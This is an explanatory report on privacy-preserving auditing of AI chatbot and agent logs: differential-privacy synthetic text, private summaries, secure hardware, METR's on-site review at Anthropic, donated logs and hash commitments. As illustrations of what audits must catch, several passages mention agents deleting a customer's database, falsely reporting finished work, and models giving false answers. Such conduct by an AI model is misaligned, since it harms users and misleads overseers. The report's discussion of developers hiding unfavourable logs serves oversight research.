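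When many people vote, the noise is small relative to the vote counts. If a million people each cast one vote among 2,000 candidates in each of ten rounds, with a total ε of 1, Laplace noise changes each count by about 14 votes, while the average candidate gets 500. But a group of 30 people with an unusual problem would be hard to tell from noise.

The larger weakness is that AugPE needs many more rounds if its first candidates are far from the private texts. Chien, Hu and colleagues (2026), who present a successor to AugPE in *MAPLE*, point out that repeatedly rewriting a review of a pizza restaurant is unlikely to produce a review of a Japanese one. Vinod and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they compared AugPE with their own method at ε = 10. AugPE did worse on hospital discharge summaries at every setting they tried, from one round to ten. It was competitive in preliminary tests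 on Yelp reviews, which resemble much of the text in models' training data. An auditor looking for a kind of failure that nobody has described before faces the same problem as with the discharge summaries, because the first candidates are unlikely to resemble that failure.

In *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024) see the same limitation in a related method by Yu and colleagues (2024), which used private responses to select similar ones from a public collection. The private data do not affect which texts that collection contains.

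### Writing one token at a time

Amin and colleagues use the logs to generate the text itself. The developer divides the logs into separate batches. For each log in a batch, it gives a language model a prompt asking for a similar text. The model computes a logit for every possible next token under each prompt. The developer limits these logits to a fixed range, averages each token's logits over the batch and draws one token at random, favouring those with high averages. It adds that token to the new text under every prompt, then repeats the process for the next token.

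Drawing a token from the averaged logits is an instance of the exponential mechanism. The batches share no logs, so a person who contributed one log affects only one batch. The privacy loss therefore does not grow with the number of batches, though it does grow with the length of the text each batch produces.

Amin and colleagues got good text with 250 logs per batch, logits limited to between −10 and 10, and a temperature of 2. With these settings, one log can change the odds of one token against another by at most about 4% (a factor of e^0.04). By the paper's simpler formula, with δ at one in a million, each batch can produce 87 tokens at ε = 1 and about 6,800 at ε = 10. A million logs would yield 4,000 passages of 87 tokens at ε = 1.

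The synthetic texts are good enough to teach a model a simple task. Amin and colleagues put 64 synthetic news items, generated at ε = 1, into the prompt of a small GPT-3 model, which then sorted real news by topic with 78.7% accuracy. Its accuracy was 84.7% with 64 real items and 24.8% with no examples.

The method can also save privacy budget on predictable tokens. The developer runs a second prompt that contains no private data, and if its predictions are nearly the same as those from the logs, the developer draws the token from the second prompt's predictions. This check uses privacy budget only when it finds a difference. The method is promising for agent logs because tool calls are full of fixed punctuation and field names. On JSON film records at ε = 1, the share of outputs with valid syntax rose from 80.6% to 95.5%, and the number of records the developer could generate rose from about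 94 to 893.

But averaging over a batch hides anything unusual. If one log in 250 shows an agent deleting a customer's database, that log can raise the odds of the word "deleted" by only 4%, and the synthetic text will almost certainly describe something else. Grouping similar logs would help. Amin and colleagues allow this as long as each log's batch depends only on that log, so a developer could use a classifier to group all suspected deletions. The developer would need roughly 250 such logs to generate one passage at these settings.

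#### Fewer logs for each passage

This method makes about 250 model calls per token, one for each log. Vinod and colleagues reduced this number by limiting only what each log adds to the public predictions. Most of a logit reflects grammar and general knowledge, which need no protection. The difference between the private and public logits has about a tenth of the spread of the private logits, so a much tighter limit causes little distortion.

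InvisibleInk also offers a safe way to draw only from the 100 or so most likely tokens. It takes the shortlist from the public predictions instead of the private text, then widens it just enough to include every token that a single log could have pushed into the top 100. In the paper's tests, this added only about ten tokens.

On discharge summaries at ε = 10, InvisibleInk scored about 71% to 74% on MAUVE, which measures how closely a set of generated texts resembles the real ones. It used 8 to 16 model calls per token, while Amin and colleagues' method needed 64 to 128 to score 70% to 72%. But the same small model scored 68.56% with no private data. At ε = 1, InvisibleInk scored 66.9% with seven summaries per text and 69.2% with 31, so the private data made no clear difference.

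Under the formula for the privacy loss, at ε = 1 and for a text of up to 500 tokens, seven summaries together can change the odds between two tokens by only about 12%, so the generated text mostly reflects what the model would have written without them. The text is still fluent, and an auditor could easily mistake it for evidence. With 250 summaries, the odds could change by a factor of about 65.

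### Training a model on the logs

A developer can also train a model on the logs and use it to generate as much text as the auditor wants. In the usual private training method, DP-SGD, each step uses a random sample of the logs. For each log in the sample, the program computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that log more likely. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size, sums the changes and adds noise before updating the model. The privacy guarantee covers the finished model, so generating more text does not weaken it.

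Amin and colleagues found that the best private training produced more useful data than their own method. However, training uses its full privacy budget up front. With only 1,024 news items, writing token by token gave better examples than training did.

*SYNAPSE* (Chakraborty and Gupta, 2026) applies private training to requests that lead agents to use tools. In its example, five clinics share a catalogue of tools but cannot share patients' requests. The clinics jointly train a model to write requests like the real ones, and they publish a noisy count of how often agents used each tool. A tool's count determines how many synthetic requests the model writes for it. An agent can then find the right tool by comparing a new request with the synthetic ones.

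In a catalogue of 2,159 tools, the search at ε = 4 returned a correct tool among the first five results for 57.2% of requests, compared with 32.3% when it used only the tools' documentation. This applies to tools that had usage records; for tools without any, the rate fell by about two points.

The counts may contain most of the useful information. In a later comparison, Chakraborty and Gupta combined the noisy counts with requests from a model that had seen no private data. This combination beat SYNAPSE on tools with records but did about eight points worse on the others. An auditor who wants to know which tools agents use could therefore get much of the answer from a private table of counts, without any synthetic text.

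The experiment provides limited evidence about real logs because language models wrote all the requests and the five "clinics" were random parts of one dataset. The noise came from public random seeds, so the published outputs have no privacy guarantee. Even with secret noise, the guarantee would cover only one request, so someone who sent ten would have a total ε of 40.

### Summaries of what people use a chatbot for

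An auditor often needs an overview more than examples. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that summarises chatbot conversations under differential privacy. The system converts each conversation to an embedding, finds cluster centres with a private algorithm and assigns each conversation to the nearest centre. It then adds noise to the size of each cluster and drops those whose noisy size is too small. A language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each conversation in a sample from each remaining cluster. The system adds noise to the keyword counts, and another prompt turns the most frequent keywords into a summary. The model that writes the summary receives only those keywords, so it cannot repeat a name or an address from a conversation.

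Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of about a million conversations and measured the share of a non-private version's topics that it recovered. With a total ε of about 17, topic coverage was 0.723. With a total ε of about 5, it was 0.078, and the number of clusters had fallen from about 3,700 to 300. A language model used as a judge picked the private summaries in 62% to 70% of comparisons, but its average scores for both the private and non-private summaries were below 1.4 out of 5.

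Losing small clusters matters most to an auditor, because a new kind of misconduct starts as a small cluster. More data can make up for the noise. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues used Urania in November 2026 on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They published about 800 clusters, some as specific as "Crying with Celebrities at Night in Convenience Stores". They state a total ε of at most 0.04 for each conversation, so even someone with 40 conversations would have a total of at most 1.6.

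Random sampling lowers that figure. Each conversation was probably left out of the sample, which gives it extra protection as long as nobody knows whether it was included. If Google had included one conversation in 42, for example, an ε of 1 within the sample would be about 0.04 overall.

The study also measured behaviour over several turns. In the clusters on social media trends, users restarted with nearly the same prompt about twice as often as they asked for a small change. An auditor could use such figures to find where a model often fails to do what people want.

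#### Answers to the auditor's questions

Clusters are a poor format for answering exact questions, such as whether users who ask for medical advice get warnings more often than users who ask for legal advice. In *SHIP*, another system from Google (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a model first lists the attributes that the questions require, such as the topic and the type of reply. The system then builds private categories for each attribute, from broad to narrow, and classifies every conversation. It releases a synthetic table with one row per imaginary conversation. The table preserves the main relationships between attributes, so the auditor can count and compare rows without using more of the privacy budget.

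On WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, an agent that saw only SHIP's output at ε = 1 answered 63.0% of the factual questions correctly. It answered 6.0% correctly with Urania's output and 45.3% with the best of the simpler tables. The comparison favors SHIP, which was built for this task, while Urania is meant for open exploration. Raising ε did not improve SHIP's accuracy, which was 53.3% at ε = 5 and 58.7% at ε = 10. At these settings, the choice of categories probably limits accuracy more than the noise does.

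SHIP failed when the order of events mattered. Chen, Ni and colleagues used it to find the path of topics in conversations that moved from one subject to another. Even at ε = 10, the released paths were much too short. SHIP treated each complete path as a category. Few conversations share the same long path, so most long paths do not pass the privacy threshold.

This problem would be extreme for agent trajectories. With ten action types and 30 steps there are 10^30 possible paths, and almost every run would be unique. No one seems to have published a test of these methods on full trajectories of language-model agents. *PrivORL* (2025) generates private trajectories for reinforcement learning, where a program learns from records of earlier actions and their rewards. Agents trained on 100,000 of its synthetic steps scored 32.7 on average, and those trained on five million scored 66.5. That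 is encouraging for training, but the trajectories contain no conversations, and a high score does not show that an auditor could accurately learn from the synthetic records what the original agents did.

### Where permute-and-flip would fit

McKenna and Sheldon list synthetic data generation among the tasks that rely on the exponential mechanism and could use permute-and-flip instead. Private Evolution would gain little from the switch. Each log counts toward only one candidate, so the developer can publish noisy counts for all 2,000 candidates at the same ε as a single selection, with noise on the same scale.

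If each person may vote for any number of the 2,000 texts, publishing all the counts with Laplace noise requires up to 2,000 times as much noise as when each person has one vote, while selecting a single winner requires no more. Permute-and-flip is then the better rule for selecting the winner.

In Urania, a conversation can add to five keyword counts, so the noise has to be five times as large as if it could add to only one. Permute-and-flip could select a cluster's most common keyword with a fifth of that noise. But if the developer needs five keywords and selects them one after another, each selection gets a fifth of the privacy budget, and the noise returns to its original scale.

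#### A decoder that was not built for privacy

Token-by-token text generation is the most obvious place to try permute-and-flip, and code for it already exists. *Permute-and-Flip: An optimally robust and watermarkable decoder for LLMs* (Zhao, Li and Wang, 2024) uses the rule to choose each token in ordinary text generation, with the logits as scores and the temperature setting the randomness. The decoder was designed for stability, meaning that a small change to the logits should not change the output probabilities much. By this measure it is as stable as normal sampling at the same temperature, and it keeps permute-and-flip's usual advantage in accuracy.

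The decoder can also mark text as machine-written. To do this, it replaces truly random noise with numbers computed from a secret key and the preceding tokens. Anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the tokens in a text got more favourable numbers than chance would explain. This conflicts with differential privacy, which requires the noise to be secret. An auditor with the key could recompute the noise behind every token, and the privacy guarantee would be lost.

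For an auditor, a stronger preference for likely tokens is also a drawback. Suppose that after a certain kind of request, the model gives a 90% chance to a next token that leads to an honest answer and a 10% chance to one that leads to a false answer. Normal sampling at temperature 1 produces the false answer 10% of the time. Permute-and-flip produces it 5.6% of the time, and it would reduce a 1% chance to about 0.5%. Synthetic logs would make rare misconduct look about half as common as it is.

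#### Thousands of selections

Writing a text privately takes one selection per token, so the slower growth of the exponential mechanism's total privacy loss becomes decisive. When one person's data change, differential privacy allows the logarithm of one output's probability to rise by ε while another's falls by ε, a spread of 2ε. The exponential mechanism limits this spread to ε, which is why its total loss grows more slowly. Durfee and Rogers (2019) used this property in *Practical Differentially Private Top-k Selection with Pay-what-you-get Composition* to prove a better bound on the total.

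*Optimal Differential Privacy Composition for Exponential Mechanisms and the Cost of Adaptivity* (Dong, Durfee and Rogers, 2019) shows that this lets a developer run about four times as many selections as the best general rule allows for the same total privacy loss, provided that the selections are fixed in advance. If each selection may depend on earlier results, as in text generation, the paper's improved bound allows about three times as many in some settings. The researchers had not expected a difference between the two cases, because the general rules set the same limit for both.

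Amin and colleagues' settings show what permute-and-flip would lose. Suppose two tokens are the only real contenders, and one log is just enough to turn a small lead into a tie. The privacy loss per token is again ρ, the measure from zero-concentrated differential privacy:

| | Exponential mechanism | Permute-and-flip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the trailing token before the change | 49.0% | 48.0% |
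| Chance after the change | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Change in the logarithm of the two probabilities | +0.020 and −0.020 | +0.040 and −0.038 |
| Privacy loss ρ per token that the developer must count | 0.0002 | 0.0008 |
| Tokens per batch of 250 logs at ε = 1 | 87 | 22 |

A better proof would make little difference. Over many tokens, the loss grows with the square of the changes in the third row, and permute-and-flip's really are almost twice as large. In this example, its ρ cannot be below 0.00077. To write 87 tokens, it would need batches of 500 logs, so the same collection would yield half as many passages.

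Lowering permute-and-flip's epsilon per selection to compensate uses up its gain in accuracy. Take two candidates and let x be the gap between their scores multiplied by ε/2Δ. The exponential mechanism picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^x). Permute-and-flip at half the epsilon picks it with probability ½e^(−x/2). The difference between the two is

$$\frac{1}{2}e^{-x/2}-\frac{1}{1+e^{x}}=\frac{(e^{x/2}-1)^2}{2e^{x/2}(1+e^{x})},$$

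which is never negative. With its epsilon halved, permute-and-flip is therefore never more accurate than the exponential mechanism in this case, and the two are equal only when the candidates are tied.

For up to about six selections with δ at one in a million, adding the epsilons gives the smallest total for both permute-and-flip and the exponential mechanism, and permute-and-flip keeps its advantage. A developer could reasonably use permute-and-flip to choose the incident report that best fits a large group of logs, and the exponential mechanism to write a page of text.

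## Other ways to let auditors work with logs

A developer can let outside auditors learn from logs without converting the logs into differentially private text. It can add noise to its answers to their questions, run their analysis inside secure hardware, or let them read the logs on its premises. Users can also donate their own logs.

| Arrangement | Who reads the raw logs | Guarantee, and who gives it | What the auditor can learn | Main cost |
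|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private text | Developer | Differential privacy, on the developer's word | Common patterns | Rare cases disappear |
| Noisy answers | Developer | Differential privacy, on the developer's word | How often a countable event happens | Every answer uses up privacy budget |
| Secure hardware | Nobody, if logs arrive encrypted | Differential privacy, enforced by public code and the chip | How often a model finds something in the logs | Engineering, and limits on model size |
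| On-site reading | Developer and auditor | Confidentiality, by contract | Exact words and order of events | Staff time and redactions |
| Donated logs | Developer and auditor | Whatever the auditor promises donors | Exact words in donors' logs | Donors are not typical users |

### Noisy answers and the privacy budget

An auditor might ask how many people received a false report that a task was finished, and the developer would answer with a noisy count. If each person's total epsilon for the year is 1, the auditor could ask ten such questions at ε = 0.1 each, and 95% of the answers would be within 30 of the true count. With a hundred questions at ε = 0.01 each, the margin would be 300, or about 160 under the sharper composition bound with δ at one in a million. Either of these larger margins could hide a failure that affects 50 people, though it would hardly matter for one that affects 50,000.

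The developer can also publish a large table once and let researchers analyse it as often as they like. Facebook did this with data on shared links.

### Facebook's dataset of shared links

In early 2020 Facebook released data on 38 million web addresses (URLs) through Social Science One, a consortium that vets academics who want company data. Users had publicly shared each URL more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. King and Persily report in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that the first version contained more than 10 trillion numbers.

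*Facebook Condor URLs Data Release* (Messing, 2020) describes a dataset with two tables. One lists the URLs, with details such as how many times users tagged each as misinformation. The other counts what people did with each URL, by month, country, age, gender and, in the United States, the political pages they followed.

The privacy unit is a single action, such as one person's click on one link. One click changes a count by one, so fairly little noise can hide it. Under group privacy, hiding everything a person did would require much more noise.

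King and Persily, who led the consortium, had expected the release to take two months, but it took twenty. They thought totals for each URL, vetted researchers and monitoring would protect users well enough. Facebook, which had paid a five-billion-dollar fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, disagreed. Its lawyers accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily call "a technological solution to a political problem", as a compromise.

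Researchers gained data on what people saw, which no internet company had given academics before. Facebook had no say in who got access or what they published. But small groups disappeared in the noise, and ordinary statistical methods gave wrong results. If a researcher uses a noisy count x to predict something else, the estimated slope shrinks on average by the factor

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x)}{\operatorname{Var}(x)+\sigma^2},$$

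where Var(x) is the variance of the true counts and σ² that of the noise. If the true counts have a standard deviation of 20 and the noise one of 10, the slope comes out at 80% of its real value. The researcher can correct this because σ is public. With several variables the noise can even reverse a sign. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed corrections for linear regressions and descriptive statistics. The results are valid but have larger standard errors.

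In 2021 Facebook admitted to a much more serious error, unrelated to the noise. It had left out users with no detectable political leanings, about half of its US users. It had shared the flawed data with at least 110 researchers, and dozens of papers relied on it, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*. The missing users were probably less polarised than the rest, which matters a great deal in research on misinformation and elections.

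ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino found the error by comparing the dataset with figures on top posts that Facebook had published separately. Facebook blamed a technical error. Evans and King's corrections could not have helped, because they work only if the counts were right before Facebook added noise. An auditor of chat logs would usually have no second source to compare them with, and a developer with something to hide would have a motive to leave logs out.

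### Analysis inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can reduce the need to trust the developer. A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the machine's owner cannot read it. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running.

Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a system that Google has put into service:

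1. A user's device encrypts a record and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it and the privacy settings they must use.
2. A key service, which also runs in secure hardware, gives the decryption key only to those programs.
3. A language model inside the hardware reads one record at a time and answers a question about it, such as what its topic is.
4. Another program counts the answers and adds noise.
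5. Only the noisy counts leave the hardware.

The source code is public, and Google records the policies and the programs' fingerprints in a public log. Anyone can check that the approved programs match the published code.

Google uses the system for Recorder, an app that transcribes speech. A small model, Gemma 3 4B, sorts transcripts by topic, but only for users who have turned on a setting called "Improve for everyone". Lagzdin and Ramage (2025) write in *Toward provably private insights into AI use* that a model inside the hardware could also grade the summaries that Recorder writes. This would be close to an audit, since it would measure an AI product's error rate without anyone reading a transcript.

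Lagzdin and Ramage give an epsilon of 1 per user for their example. But Cheu and colleagues explain that the system's privacy unit is a single upload, so the guarantee for a whole user depends on how often the device uploads.

The main gap for an auditor is that the hardware verifies privacy but not accuracy. The policy fixes epsilon, delta and the counting program but not the prompt given to the language model, because the privacy guarantee holds for any prompt. A developer could use a prompt that misses most failures, and the auditor couldn't tell from the policy. An audit would need a policy that also fixes the prompt and the model.

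The operator can also add invented records, which would distort the counts. The noise keeps invented records from exposing a real user, but only if every step is private. Cheu and colleagues give an example in which the system sets its noise from the 83rd percentile of the number of groups each record belongs to. Alice's record is either in the group "normal" or in both "normal" and "embarrassing". An attacker adds 82 records that are in one group and 17 that are in both. The 83rd percentile is then 1 if Alice's record is only in "normal" and 2 if it is in both, so it reveals whether she is in "embarrassing". Google's system therefore computes the percentile privately.

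An operator may still learn something from the length of encrypted data or from the timing and memory access patterns of programs. Users also have to trust that the chip maker is not working with the operator. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that combines cryptography with the hardware so that less depends on any one party.

A phone can encrypt a transcript before Google receives it, but a cloud chatbot usually needs an unencrypted message to answer it. Secure hardware would therefore protect users from the auditor but not from the developer. Protecting them from both would require running the chatbot inside the hardware too. This is expensive for large models, and in 2025 Google was still working on support for models above 20 billion parameters.

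### Reading on site: METR at Anthropic

To investigate a single incident, an auditor can read the raw record at the developer's premises, using the developer's computers and under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor then sees everything relevant, but the public learns only what the auditor is allowed to publish.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked under such terms from August 12 to October 29, 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The data included training metrics, computing use, forecasts and benchmark scores for internal models, according to a passage from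 METR's report in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. These are company secrets rather than customers' conversations, but an auditor reading logs would face the same problem of publishing conclusions without the evidence.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. In the public part of the evidence, a combined benchmark score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

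Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the report, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check that evidence. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table describing what it could not show, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

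The access still produced findings that outsiders could not have made without it. In August Anthropic had publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

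In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Differential privacy with each response as the unit would have hidden this kind of error.

Differential privacy also could not have replaced the redactions, because it hides what one record adds to a result, and Anthropic wanted to hide the results themselves, such as how fast its algorithms were improving. Adding enough noise to hide a trend like that would leave no useful result to publish.

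The arrangement also left METR dependent on Anthropic. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. METR noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

Anthropic has since agreed to somewhat stricter terms. In October 2026 it gave six METR employees desks, company equipment and access like that of its own risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings and may redact only categories of information set in advance, but it decides what belongs in those categories. It compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside banks, though bank examiners report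 to a government that can compel the bank to cooperate. The company plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support such evaluators.

### Logs that users donate

Users can give an auditor their own logs, with the exact words and order of events intact. This requires little help from the developer if users can export their histories. It works well for investigating complaints, because the person who complains usually wants someone to read the log.

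Donated logs are poor evidence of how common a harm is. Suppose 1% of users have experienced some harm and they are three times as likely to donate as everyone else. Among donors, the rate will be

$$\frac{3\times 0.01}{3\times 0.01+0.99}\approx 2.9\%.$$

The auditor can correct this only if they know how much more willing the harmed users were to donate. Recruiting donors from an existing survey would help, since the auditor could compare those who agreed with those who refused. King and Persily described a similar plan, in which people who had answered academic surveys could let researchers link their answers to their Facebook activity.

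Consent also covers only the donor. A woman who donates a conversation about her brother's chemotherapy cannot consent for him, so the auditor still has to protect the text.

### Checking that no logs are missing

An auditor cannot tell from randomised text whether the developer deleted unfavourable logs before randomising the rest. Differential privacy makes such deletions harder to detect, because the limit on detecting an incident in one person's logs applies equally to detecting that those logs are missing.

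The developer can, however, commit to a set of logs before anyone asks about them. It computes a hash of each log, a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until one hash remains. It publishes this final hash every day. If the developer later alters or removes a log, the logs will no longer produce the published hash.

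The developer can prove that one log belongs to a set of 20 million by showing only about 25 other hashes, or 800 bytes. The developer should add a long secret random number to each log before hashing it, since otherwise anyone could guess a short message, hash it and see whether it matches.

A commitment cannot show that the developer included every log in the first place. For that, the auditor needs evidence from outside, as Giglietto did. Users' apps could store a receipt for each conversation, and the auditor could check whether the developer can prove that those conversations are in the set. If the developer left out a share f of all logs, the chance that m randomly chosen receipts reveal at least one omission is

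$$1-(1-f)^m .$$

If the developer omitted 1% of the logs, 300 receipts would give the auditor a 95% chance of detecting the omission. If the developer omitted only the 200 worst logs out of 20 million, the auditor would need about 300,000 receipts for the same chance. A donated log from someone who was harmed is far more useful in this case, because it is among the logs that the developer had most reason to leave out.

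Supervised sampling can test whether the developer labelled the logs honestly. The developer first commits to the logs and the labels, so that it cannot prepare the sample. A public lottery then picks some logs at random, and the auditor reads them on site. If 300 randomly chosen logs labelled "harmless" contain no harm, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all logs with that label contain any.

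Attested code can show that the published statistics came from the committed logs. A program in secure hardware would read the logs, recompute their hash and stop if it differed from the published hash. The attestation would cover the hash, the prompt, the model and epsilon. In the system that Cheu and colleagues describe, the policy limits how many times an upload may enter a result but does not require the operator to include every upload.

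The program should also draw the noise only once. Otherwise, a developer could rerun the count until the noise was favourable. With a true count of 10 and ε = 1, about one run in 300 gives 5 or less, so this could take only minutes. Google's key service already keeps a record of used privacy budget that the operator cannot reset without destroying the decryption keys.

### Private counts first, then a few raw cases

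An audit could combine these tools in two stages. Suppose 20 million people use an agent. The developer publishes a hash of its logs every day, and the auditor and developer agree on ten kinds of failure. Every three months, an attested program checks each person's logs for all ten and publishes how many people each one affected.

One person can appear in all ten counts, so at ε = 1 the Laplace noise has a scale of 10, and 95% of the noisy counts are within 30 of their true values. Anyone may read and analyse the noisy counts. Over four quarters, each person's total epsilon for these counts is 4.

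In the second stage, the auditor reads cases from any category with a published count above 50. A category with no real cases would pass this threshold about 0.3% of the time. If the published count for false reports of finished work is 200, for example, a public lottery picks 60 of the flagged people and 300 unflagged people, and the auditor reads their relevant logs on site.

If 45 of the 60 cases are genuine, the auditor can estimate that about 150 of the flagged people received a false report. The auditor should also add noise to the 45 before publishing it. If that noise is set at a further ε of 1, the estimate would be accurate to within about 30 people, allowing for sampling error and both sets of noise. The auditor would have read the logs of only one user in 56,000.

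The design is poor at catching failures that the program misses. Even if none of the 300 unflagged people received a false report, up to 1% of all users (200,000 people) could have. The auditor could look for missed cases more efficiently by sampling the ones that were hardest for the program to classify. The auditor would find failures outside the ten categories only by luck or in donated logs. The developer would still control the building, so the contract should let an outside arbiter settle disputes about redactions.

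Choosing categories from the published counts is safe because those counts are already public, but choosing people within a category can reveal private information about them. Among all users, one in 100,000 has a flag for false reports, compared with one in six on the reading list. A clerk who sees only the list of accounts therefore learns that each person on it is far more likely than the average user to have been flagged.

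The number of cases an auditor reads can also reveal information. If the auditor announces that it read all three cases in a category, it has published an exact count. Every category should therefore have the same sample size, with unflagged cases making up any shortfall.

A published description of a single case has no differential privacy. Readers who know that a small design firm lost its files in March may recognise the firm even if the description doesn't name it. The auditor can ask the customer for permission to publish, but the customer then learns that strangers have read the log. If the customer refuses, the auditor can publish only the type of failure.
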